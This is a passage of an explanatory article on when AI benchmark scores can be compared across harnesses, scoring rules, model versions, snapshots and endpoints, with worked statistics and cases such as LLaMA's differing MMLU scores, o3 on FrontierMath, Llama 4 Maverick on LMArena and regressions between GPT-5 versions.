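# Comparing AI evaluation results across model versions, endpoints, system prompts and routing

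## What a benchmark score measures and when two scores can be compared

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. AI developers and independent evaluators run language models on benchmarks and publish the results, usually as percentages, which other people use to rank models or to judge whether a new version improves on the last. The percentage depends on the whole test setup, although these comparisons treat it as a property of the model alone. The setup includes the model's weights (the numerical values it acquired in training), the servers it runs on, any instructions added by the company running it, and the software that asks the questions and marks the answers. A change in anything else on this list can change the percentage even if the weights stay the same.

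Developers often put new weights behind an existing model name, rival companies sell access to the same open model, and evaluators often rewrite their test software. Anyone comparing a model that scored 82% with one that scored 78% therefore has to find out what else differed between the two tests, and then whether chance could explain the four-point gap.

### From one question to a percentage

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. One of its questions is about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The benchmark file stores it as one row, called an *item*, which contains the question, four possible answers and the letter of the correct answer. The correct answer is A, that the crisis damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism.

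The row goes first to the *harness*, the software that sends a benchmark's items to the model, collects the answers and scores them. The harness puts the question inside a *prompt template*, fixed wording that tells the model what to do. Templates vary even for simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four harnesses on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found four different templates. The template in the harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, ends with a request to think step by step. The one in OpenAI's simple-evals includes that request and also requires the last line to be the word "Answer" followed by a letter. The script that OpenAI published with its open gpt-oss models puts the question first, followed by a request for a letter. The default *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice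 of words is, was 0 in EleutherAI's harness (for models behind an API), 0.5 in simple-evals and 1.0 in the gpt-oss script. Many harnesses also put a few solved examples before the question, usually five for MMLU.

The finished prompt goes to an *endpoint*, the network address, with its settings, through which outsiders call a model. The company that runs the endpoint, called the *provider*, may not be the one that developed the model. The provider can add a *system prompt*, instructions that come before the user's message and are often hidden from the user. It can also run a *router*, software that selects which model or server answers a request.

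Behind the endpoint, inference software runs the model's weights on processors. It splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. This process can also affect results. Epoch AI's list of causes includes the choice of inference program, outdated formatting templates and the way a provider splits a model across processors, which has a small but measurable effect.

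The harness then has to find the answer in the reply. This step, *answer extraction*, usually relies on a pattern search for a letter in the expected place, so a reply that reaches the correct answer, A, but words it in a form the pattern misses scores 0. The harness compares the extracted letter with the key and records 1 or 0. The last step is averaging, and the official MMLU script takes the mean over all questions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three years of developing EleutherAI's harness, reports that taking the mean of the 57 subject scores instead gives a result several points away.

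Not every part of the setup affects the score every time. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%. It could not distinguish this spread from chance, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. So for a current reasoning model on a plain multiple-choice test, the exact template may make little difference.

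### One model at 63.7 and at 48.8

In 2023, differences between implementations of MMLU changed one model's score by about 15 points. Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B, then the top model, scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face investigated by running the same models through three implementations: the original code from the Berkeley team that created the benchmark, Stanford's HELM suite, and EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used. LLaMA 65B scored 63.6 with the original code, 63.7 with HELM and 48.8 with EleutherAI's harness.

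The three implementations used nearly identical prompts, each with five solved examples. The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject, while EleutherAI's harness omitted that line and added the word "Choices" before the options. The main difference was what they checked for in the model's output.

The original code compared the probabilities of four tokens, the letters A to D, and took the most probable as the model's answer. It ignored the rest of the vocabulary, so a model could earn the point even when its most probable next token was not a letter. HELM compared the text the model generated with the correct letter, so the model scored zero on a question if it generated some other word instead.

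EleutherAI's harness computed the probability of each option's letter and full text together, by adding the log probabilities of the tokens, and chose the most probable of the four options. On the question about the financial crisis, it therefore compared four sentences with different wording, whereas the original code compared only the four letters. A model can put most of its probability on the letter A and still assign a higher probability to another option's sentence because of how it is worded.

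| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

These are MMLU scores in percent for five of the eight models that Hugging Face tested. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, enough that chance moves a score by less than one point up or down, so it cannot explain a gap of 15. The gap also varies by model, so adding 15 points to every score on the leaderboard would not fix the comparison. LLaMA 65B scored 14.8 points lower with EleutherAI's harness than with the original code, while Falcon-40B scored only 3.1 points lower, which put Falcon-40B ahead. Falcon-7B, which did no better than guessing with the original code, scored 9.6 points higher with the harness.

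Contributors to EleutherAI's harness soon rewrote its MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. Scores still depended on how a test was implemented. Biderman and colleagues later tried two prompt styles on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. In one style, the harness ranks the texts of the answers. In the other, it lists the options and ranks their letters. Switching from texts to letters raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%.

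### When a difference belongs to the model

The chain above reduces to a function of five things plus chance:

$$S = f(a, c, h, d, r) + \varepsilon$$

The *artifact* $a$ is the thing under test: a fixed set of weights and any fixed software that is part of the claim. The access configuration $c$ is everything between the test software and the weights, including the endpoint, the inference software, the provider's system prompt and any router. The harness $h$ includes its template, solved examples and sampling settings. The test data $d$ are the items in a specific version of the file. The scoring rule $r$ covers answer extraction, marking and averaging. Harness software usually applies the scoring rule too, but the LLaMA case is a good reason to give the rule its own symbol.

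Two scores are *comparable*, as evidence about their artifacts, when $c$, $h$, $d$ and $r$ match or when someone has shown that the mismatched ones do not matter. To show this, an evaluator holds the artifact fixed, changes only the suspect part and checks that the score changes little compared with the difference in dispute. For LLaMA 65B, the weights and questions were the same, but the template differed slightly and the scoring rule differed a great deal, so the 15-point difference comes from $h$ and $r$. A mismatch that does not matter for one artifact may still matter for another, since the scoring rule lowered LLaMA's score and raised Falcon-7B's.

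Comparability is different from reproducibility and validity. A score is reproducible if someone who repeats the test with everything unchanged gets the same number, within chance. Anyone with the right version of EleutherAI's harness could have reproduced the 48.8, but it still would not have been comparable with 63.7. A test is valid if it measures the ability that people take it to measure, and two models can have comparable scores on a test that doesn't. Biderman and colleagues point out that people rarely care about a benchmark score except as a stand-in for some broader ability, and they cite research in which tests that rank answer probabilities disagree with tests that mark written answers.

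A score *transfers* when it predicts, within stated error, the score under another configuration. Scores from one harness may support a fair comparison of two models through their developers' own endpoints but poorly predict how either model will perform in a chat product with a long system prompt. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that the American standards institute NIST closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

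### Weights, agent systems and products

The evaluator chooses what counts as the artifact, and that choice determines which differences invalidate a comparison and which ones the comparison is meant to measure. The artifact may be a set of weights. It may be an agent system, meaning a model plus a *scaffold*, the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop. Or it may be a deployed product, such as a chat service or a coding tool, as customers get it.

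In the position paper *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both models ran in the same scaffold, the four-point difference supports a claim about how the models compare in that scaffold. If each model came with its own separately tuned agent, the difference supports a claim about the two complete systems and provides little evidence about the models inside them.

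Two decisions determine which claim a comparison can support. The *candidate boundary* lists the components of the candidate, the thing being compared. The *condition policy* sets whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed, is matched only in substance, or varies according to a plan the evaluators announce beforehand. Varying the conditions as planned while keeping the candidate fixed tests robustness, which is whether a result holds across a declared range of conditions.

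For example, when an agent's history grows longer than the model can take in at once, the scaffold has to cut, summarise or store parts of it. For a claim about weights, every model needs the same memory policy, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the scaffold discarded an observation the model needed. For a claim about agent systems, better memory is a fair advantage and counts towards the score.

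Zhu and colleagues treat an agent in commercial use as another complete system. Deployed products arguably belong in a separate category, because the provider can change the system prompt, the router or the weights without notice, and an outside evaluator cannot keep them fixed, so a score describes the product as it was on the dates of the test.

Critics object that a common scaffold may suit one family of models better than another, and that it gives no credit to teams whose advance lies in planning or tools. Zhu and colleagues accept that no reference scaffold is neutral, so they allow only the conclusion that one model outperformed another *under the declared configuration*. They propose a separate ranking of agent systems for teams with better tools. Epoch AI similarly considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, but says that finding out what the best systems can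 do requires testing the leading products, which makes the results somewhat less reproducible. Changing the scaffold alone can change an agent's score by more than ten percent.

For direct comparison, Zhu and colleagues require that two scores address the same target, use the same rule for drawing the candidate boundary and follow compatible condition policies. What makes policies compatible depends on the target:

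- Comparisons of models share all the conditions outside the model.
- Comparisons of agent systems may let prompts, memory and tool handling differ where these belong to the candidate, under common rules for tasks, environment, marking and resources.
- Comparisons of robustness use the same set of declared conditions, or come with an explicit analysis of how the two sets relate.

Within each condition, the evaluators also align the task set, scoring rule, aggregation method and treatment of uncertainty. Components may still differ if the declared target allows it. Official guidance is so far less developed for agents. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the site of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agent evaluations, partly because scaffold design and test environment configuration raise further questions.

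Benchmarks also change between releases, as maintainers correct questions and fix harness bugs. Anyone who adds a new model's score to an old ranking after such a revision assumes that it would have shifted all the earlier models' scores by a similar amount. Zhu and colleagues propose checking this assumption with a bridge. The maintainers run some "anchor" candidates under both the old and new configurations, on the same tasks where possible. They then check how far the scores move, whether the ranking holds, and whether any candidate moves differently from the rest. If the shifts are roughly uniform and the ranking is stable, the maintainers may present the releases as one linked series, with versions marked and the bridge results published. Otherwise, the releases count as separate competitions. A bridge works only within one target and one candidate boundary, so it cannot turn a score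 for an agent system into a score for the weights inside it.

Hugging Face's 2023 numbers can be used to check retrospectively whether scores from different evaluation code can be linked. Between the original code and HELM, the eight models' scores changed by at most 2.4 points. The top five models kept their order, and only three models near the guessing level of 25% changed places. A maintainer could reasonably link those two series, at least for models well above guessing. Between the original code and EleutherAI's harness, the changes ranged from −14.8 to +9.6 points, which is too inconsistent to justify a link.

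### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose that everything except the artifact does match. The two models at 82% and 78% took the same test of 198 questions, and what remains is the term $\varepsilon$. Evaluators measure it with the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed score and the score that the model would get over an endless supply of similar questions. For answers marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, with $p$ for the share of right answers and $n$ for the number of questions:

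$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 198} = 0.028$, or 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or 5.6 points. The difference between two scores includes the error of both. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, about 4.0 points, and the 95% margin is 7.9 points. Two models scoring around 80% must therefore differ by almost eight points before a reader who has only the two percentages can rule out chance at the 95% level.

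An evaluator who has kept the individual answers can do better. Imagine that the results fall out like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 148 | 14 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 30 |

Model A has 162 right answers (81.8%) and model B has 154 (77.8%). On 178 questions the two agree, and these contribute nothing to the difference. The whole lead comes from the 14 questions that only A got right, less the 6 that only B got right: $(14 - 6)/198$, or 4.0 points. The standard error of this paired difference also depends on the disagreements. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning that compares models before and after training, uses this formula, where $b$ and $c$ are the two counts of disagreement:

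$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\sqrt{(b + c) - (c - b)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{20 - 64/198}}{198} = 0.022$$

The standard error of the lead is 2.2 points. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives a *z* value of 1.8, just short of the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.4 to 8.4 points. Without pairing, the same scores would give a *z* of 1.0.

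With as few as 20 disagreements, the bell-curve approximation behind *z* is rough. *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons (Chandrahas, 2026), switches to the exact McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25. The test treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss and calculates how often 20 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6, which is about 12% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time, so a 15 to 5 result would count as significant.

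Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the unpaired case to two students who sat an exam in different years. The student with the higher mark may have had the easier paper, which can't be the explanation when both sit the same one. In Miller's algebra, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two models' question-level scores, divided by $n$. The reduction is larger when the models are more alike, so it should be greatest for the comparisons that matter most in version tracking, such as a model against its own update. It is not guaranteed to be large, though. In the fine-tuning study just mentioned, the paired standard errors ranged from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

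Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that two models' scores cannot be paired question by question when the models answered different questions or when a publisher releases only the averages. Chandrahas had only the averages when he tested nine models' MMLU scores from a table in Meta's Llama 3 report, so he had to treat the scores as independent. He also corrected for the 36 pairs that nine models make, because testing more pairs gives chance more opportunities to produce a "significant" gap. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. With the individual answers, the number of non-significant gaps could only have been lower.

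The same model can also answer the same question differently when asked twice. Wang separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the particular choice of questions in the benchmark. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. In Miller's example with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

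To test whether two endpoints give the same results on a particular set of questions, an evaluator needs to count only the prediction noise. An evaluator making a claim about general ability must also count the data noise. In its report AI 800-3, NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from "generalized accuracy" over the population of similar questions, and it estimated the latter for 22 models on three benchmarks.

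Published error bars are often too narrow. Some benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as one problem in ten languages or several questions about one passage, and a group carries less information than the same number of unrelated questions. In Miller's data, correcting for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. Error bars can also be too narrow when a benchmark is small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are more reliable on small samples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found typical reported standard errors to be 40 to 60% too small.

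A difference between two scores can be statistically significant even when it comes from mismatched configurations rather than different models. LLaMA 65B received two different MMLU scores in 2023, and the formula for independent scores, with MMLU's 14,042 questions, gives a *z* of about 25 for the difference between them.

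## Model versions: one name, several models

One model name can refer to several different sets of weights. A developer may test one version and release another, or replace the version behind a name after outsiders have tested it. Two scores under one name can therefore differ because the weights differ, even if the harness, questions and scoring rule are the same.

### What a model name promises

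Developers group related models into a *family*, such as GPT-5 or Llama 4. Members of a family can differ in size, training and price, so the family name identifies who built a model and roughly when, but not which weights it has. The weights change step by step during training, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of them saved at one point. All copies of the same checkpoint have identical weights. Outsiders can work with checkpoints directly only if the developer publishes the files, as Meta did with Llama 4.

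Customers reach most commercial models through an endpoint and choose one by sending its identifier. Some identifiers include a date, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16 and gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a results page for a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A dated identifier usually names a *snapshot*, a version that the provider says it will keep unchanged. An *alias* is a name the provider may point to a different model at any time. Aliases suit customers who always want the newest version, but a series of scores collected under one alias may come from several models.

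A model's name does not always show whether the model behind it can change. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three OpenAI models under the identifiers gpt-5.4, gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol, none of which has a date. Anyone using such a name has to check the provider's documentation to find out.

Customers who want stable behaviour *pin* a snapshot, so their software always requests that exact identifier. Pinning protects them from a silent change of model, but the provider can still change the filters, hardware or hidden instructions around it. Pinning also works only until the provider retires the snapshot. Commercial providers retire models on published schedules, as Xu and Wu describe, and customers must then move to a successor or lose access. OpenAI's guidance supports moving either one version at a time or directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

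### When two versions count as the same model

If a provider adds a safety filter that blocks some requests but doesn't change the weights, a claim about the weights still holds, because an evaluator who ran them without the filter would get the same scores as before. For a claim about the product, the filter creates a new version. If it blocks a harmless biology question, the harness marks the answer wrong, and the product's score falls even though the model's knowledge of biology hasn't changed.

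If the provider rounds the weights to lower precision to save memory, the result is a new artifact by the strict definition, because the weights have changed even though the training hasn't. The rounding may make no measurable difference on a given benchmark, but somebody has to test that before applying the old score to the rounded model.

Another week of *fine-tuning*, or extra training on a chosen set of examples, creates a new checkpoint even if the developer keeps the name. The old score is least trustworthy after fine-tuning, because developers do it to change how a model responds. They may make the model more pleasant to talk to and accidentally make it worse at mathematics. Testing both versions under the same conditions can show whether the old score still applies. In two well-known cases from 2025, developers published scores for versions that customers could not use.

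### o3 in December 2024 and April 2025

OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024. It is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Such models usually do better with more computing power for each problem, which researchers call *test-time compute*. In a livestream, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that existing models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, while o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings" solved over 25%, according to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana reposted. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath. Epoch AI acknowledges both the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

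OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI independently scored the released model at about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* dates those results to 18 April.

| | OpenAI's result | Epoch AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Preview version, December 2024 | Public release, April 2025 |
| Test-time compute | "Aggressive" setting | Probably less |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch AI's own |
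| Problems | 180, from the November 2024 set | 290, from the February 2025 set |

Chance does not plausibly explain the gap between 25% on 180 problems and 10% on 290. The formula for independent scores gives a *z* of about 4. The change of problems probably does not explain the whole gap either. If Epoch AI kept the original 180 problems in the larger set, a model that solved 25% of them and failed every new problem would still have scored about 15% overall.

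Test-time compute probably explains much of the difference. According to the TechCrunch report, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3 that matched Epoch AI's later result. OpenAI's own scores therefore ranged from about 10% to over 25%, depending on how it ran the model, and the headlines used the top of the range.

The weights had changed too. The evidence comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that maintains ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gave the preview 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two were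 different models and described how they differed:

- The preview handled only text, while the release also accepts images.
- OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training, but did not train the release on it directly.
- OpenAI had fine-tuned the release for chat and other products.
- The release does not offer as much test-time compute as the preview had.

Because all of these changed together, we can't tell from the scores how much each one mattered. Missing answers also complicate the comparison. At the medium setting, o3 returned answers for only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well below the preview. At the high setting it returned only 37 answers, of which 82% were right. ARC Prize kept that figure off the leaderboard because too few answers had come back. Those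 that did also tended to be for easier tasks, so the figure probably overstates the model's ability, and comparing it with the preview's 87.5% could wrongly suggest that little had changed.

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in an April livestream that the company had optimised the production model for speed and real-world use, and that this might cause "disparities" in benchmark results. TechCrunch did not accuse OpenAI of lying, which seems fair, since Chen had mentioned the aggressive setting when he announced the result. Still, a customer who bought access to "o3" in April because of the December figure got a model with different weights and less compute.

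### Llama 4 Maverick, second and 32nd

The Llama 4 case is clearer because both versions went through the same ranking. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into a rating similar to the Elo system in chess. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newsletter article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* noted that this version was optimised for conversation and was not the one people could download.

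Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his website, attributed the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", and the LMArena entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, but that nothing on the site indicated that the result did not apply to the freely available model. According to the same article, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model.

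LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. It said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the published comparisons, the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted (The Decoder, 2025), which suggests how it was customised. Visitors may have been voting partly for style.

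When LMArena added the downloadable version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, it ranked about 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of them already fairly old by then. The platform and voting method were the same for both versions, so most of the 30-place drop probably comes from the model itself. The drop does not show that the released Maverick was worse at mathematics or coding, because LMArena's votes do not measure those skills directly.

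Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, made a broader accusation in a *Financial Times* interview in January 2026, saying that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If he is right, Meta's published scores for Llama 4 do not all describe the same model, and no single model may have been able to achieve them all. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving to start his own company, and The Decoder describes the interview as an attack on Meta's whole AI operation. In the quoted remarks, he does not say which models Meta used for which benchmarks, so readers cannot tell from them which scores to discount.

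### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also update a model while outsiders are still testing it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed 3 of 10 runs of a cyber evaluation. In May it reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint under the same name. These results alone don't show that a few weeks of extra training doubled the model's success rate.

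Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to support that conclusion. The older checkpoint completed 3 of its runs and the newer one completed 6. If they were equally capable, chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The 95% Wilson intervals are also wide, running from 11% to 60% for the older checkpoint and from 31% to 83% for the newer one.

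Because the older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the newer one would have needed at least 9 successes in 10 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the Institute would have needed about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but the results are compatible with anything from no improvement to a large one. Long agent runs are expensive, so evaluators have good reason to publish the number of runs and the exact checkpoint along with the success rate.

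### The 2023 dispute over whether ChatGPT got worse

In 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the complaint in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by comparing the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In their most striking result, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

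Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that the update had only changed the default guess. They raised a similar objection to the programming test, which counted a reply as a failure if it did not run exactly as written. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, so correct programs could fail.

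Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-prime numbers and still found a drop, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. That is arguably also a change in behaviour, since a different prompt might have restored the reasoning.

A lower score after an update is weak evidence of lost capability until someone has varied the prompt and the scoring rule. A researcher who wants to know what a model can do needs to try other prompts and accept answers with stray formatting. The distinction between behaviour and capability matters less to a company whose software runs the model's code automatically, because its product breaks whether the model has lost the ability to write the code or only changed how it formats it.

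### Items that got worse while the average rose

The 2023 study compared average scores on whole tasks. An average can stay level or rise even when a model gets worse at many individual questions, as long as it gets better at others. Xu and Wu measured how often this happens with recent models. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, they asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each, for a total of 135,000 replies. They changed only the model identifier between models and kept reasoning effort at "medium".

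Xu and Wu took their questions from three public benchmarks. SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge, Omni-MATH hard contains olympiad mathematics problems, and IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. They chose these from eleven candidates by looking for questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time, because a question that every model always gets right or always gets wrong cannot reveal a change. Older benchmarks had few questions in that range. Only 2 of the 30 they sampled from MMLU-Pro qualified.

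Each model attempted every question 50 times, which gave a success rate for each question. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. For example, a question that one model answered correctly 45 times out of 50 and its successor only 30 times would count. They corrected for the number of questions tested, to keep false alarms to about 5% of the questions flagged. As a further check, they shuffled the replies between the old and new model 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question appeared to change reliably.

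| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (500) | +2.3 | 41 | 25 |
| | Omni-MATH hard (100) | +7.3 | 17 | 6 |
| | IFBench (300) | +1.9 | 34 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 38 | 22 |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9 | 15 |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 20 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 54 | 24 |
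| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10 | 5 |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 32 | 40 |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose on all three benchmarks, but the newer model did reliably worse on 56 of the 900 questions, or about 6%. A customer who looked only at the averages would have missed this. Results got worse on 77 questions in the next upgrade and on 69 in the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Even in the upgrade that lowered the IFBench average by 3.9 points, results improved on 20 IFBench questions. These counts are calculated from the percentages that Xu and Wu report.

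A conventional test that asks each question once would have measured these changes poorly. Xu and Wu simulated one by drawing a single reply per question from their archive. Across the three upgrades, they had found 202 cases where answers to a question became reliably worse, but only 87 of these appeared in the single draw as a right answer turning wrong. The draw contained 175 right-to-wrong changes in all, so about half were not reliable regressions. In an earlier study of small open models, which Xu and Wu cite, asking once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed.

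The IFBench results bear on the old argument over whether a lower score reflects a change in behaviour or in capability. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that forgives certain differences in surface format. The strict score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the loose score fell by only 0.04. Correct replies fell by 585 out of 15,000 per model, and format failures rose by 581. Nearly all of the decline came from answers in the wrong format, much like the code in 2023 that failed because of its formatting marks. Format failures do not explain the 4.1-point fall on Omni-MATH hard in the same upgrade, because GPT-5.6 Sol had none on that test.

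Model versions can use different amounts of computation at the same settings. On Omni-MATH hard at medium effort, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of about 7,650 tokens per reply, while GPT-5.5 wrote about 3,700 and scored higher. "Medium" evidently means something different for each version, so a comparison at equal settings differs from one at equal token use.

The percentages are probably higher than most customers would see, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models were inconsistent. They also studied only one company's models, and they finished all the GPT-5.4 requests before starting on GPT-5.5, and those before GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI changed something on its servers during the fortnight, the effect could therefore be mistaken for a difference between versions. Even so, every upgrade made the answers to some questions reliably worse on every benchmark, and customers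 cannot tell from an average whether their own tasks would be affected. They can find out by running those tasks repeatedly on both versions while both are still available.

### When a snapshot disappears

After a provider retires a snapshot, nobody outside the company can run that comparison. Software that still requests the old identifier gets an error, which researchers may not notice. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) asked language models to rate research papers from 0 to 10 on their potential to redirect their field. To check whether the ratings depended on the choice of model, Huang repeated them on a sample of 2,000 papers with models from several companies.

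One of the models Huang chose was claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, a snapshot that Anthropic had already retired. The endpoint returned a "404 Not Found" error for every request. Huang's software did not report the errors, and the run ended without a valid rating for any of the 2,000 papers. Huang found the cause by sending a few single requests, then switched to claude-sonnet-4-6 and disclosed the change in an appendix.

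The failure was easy to spot because every rating was missing. It could have been much harder to spot if the software had recorded each error as a 0, which is a valid rating on Huang's scale and would have made the model seem to rate unusually harshly. On an ordinary benchmark, a harness that marks failed requests as wrong answers would give a retired model a score of 0%. If the provider retired the model halfway through a run, the score could be believable but false.

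Switching to a newer model solves the practical problem, but the new ratings describe a different model. Huang's five models agreed only moderately with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.60, so one model's ratings cannot simply replace another's. Xu and Wu prepared for their models' retirement by publishing every reply with its time and the model identifier the endpoint returned. After OpenAI withdraws the models, other researchers can still score those replies under a different rule, but they cannot collect new ones.

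## Endpoints: the same weights on different servers

A pinned snapshot fixes a model's weights, but the provider still decides how to run them. When several companies host the same open model from the same published files, its benchmark score can differ widely between hosts because of their server software and settings.

An *inference engine* is the software that runs a model's weights. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five engines and, as a reference, on transformers, Hugging Face's standard library. They kept the weights, prompts and graphics processor (GPU) the same, set the temperature to 0 and sent one request at a time. The table shows some of the models' scores, in percent, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

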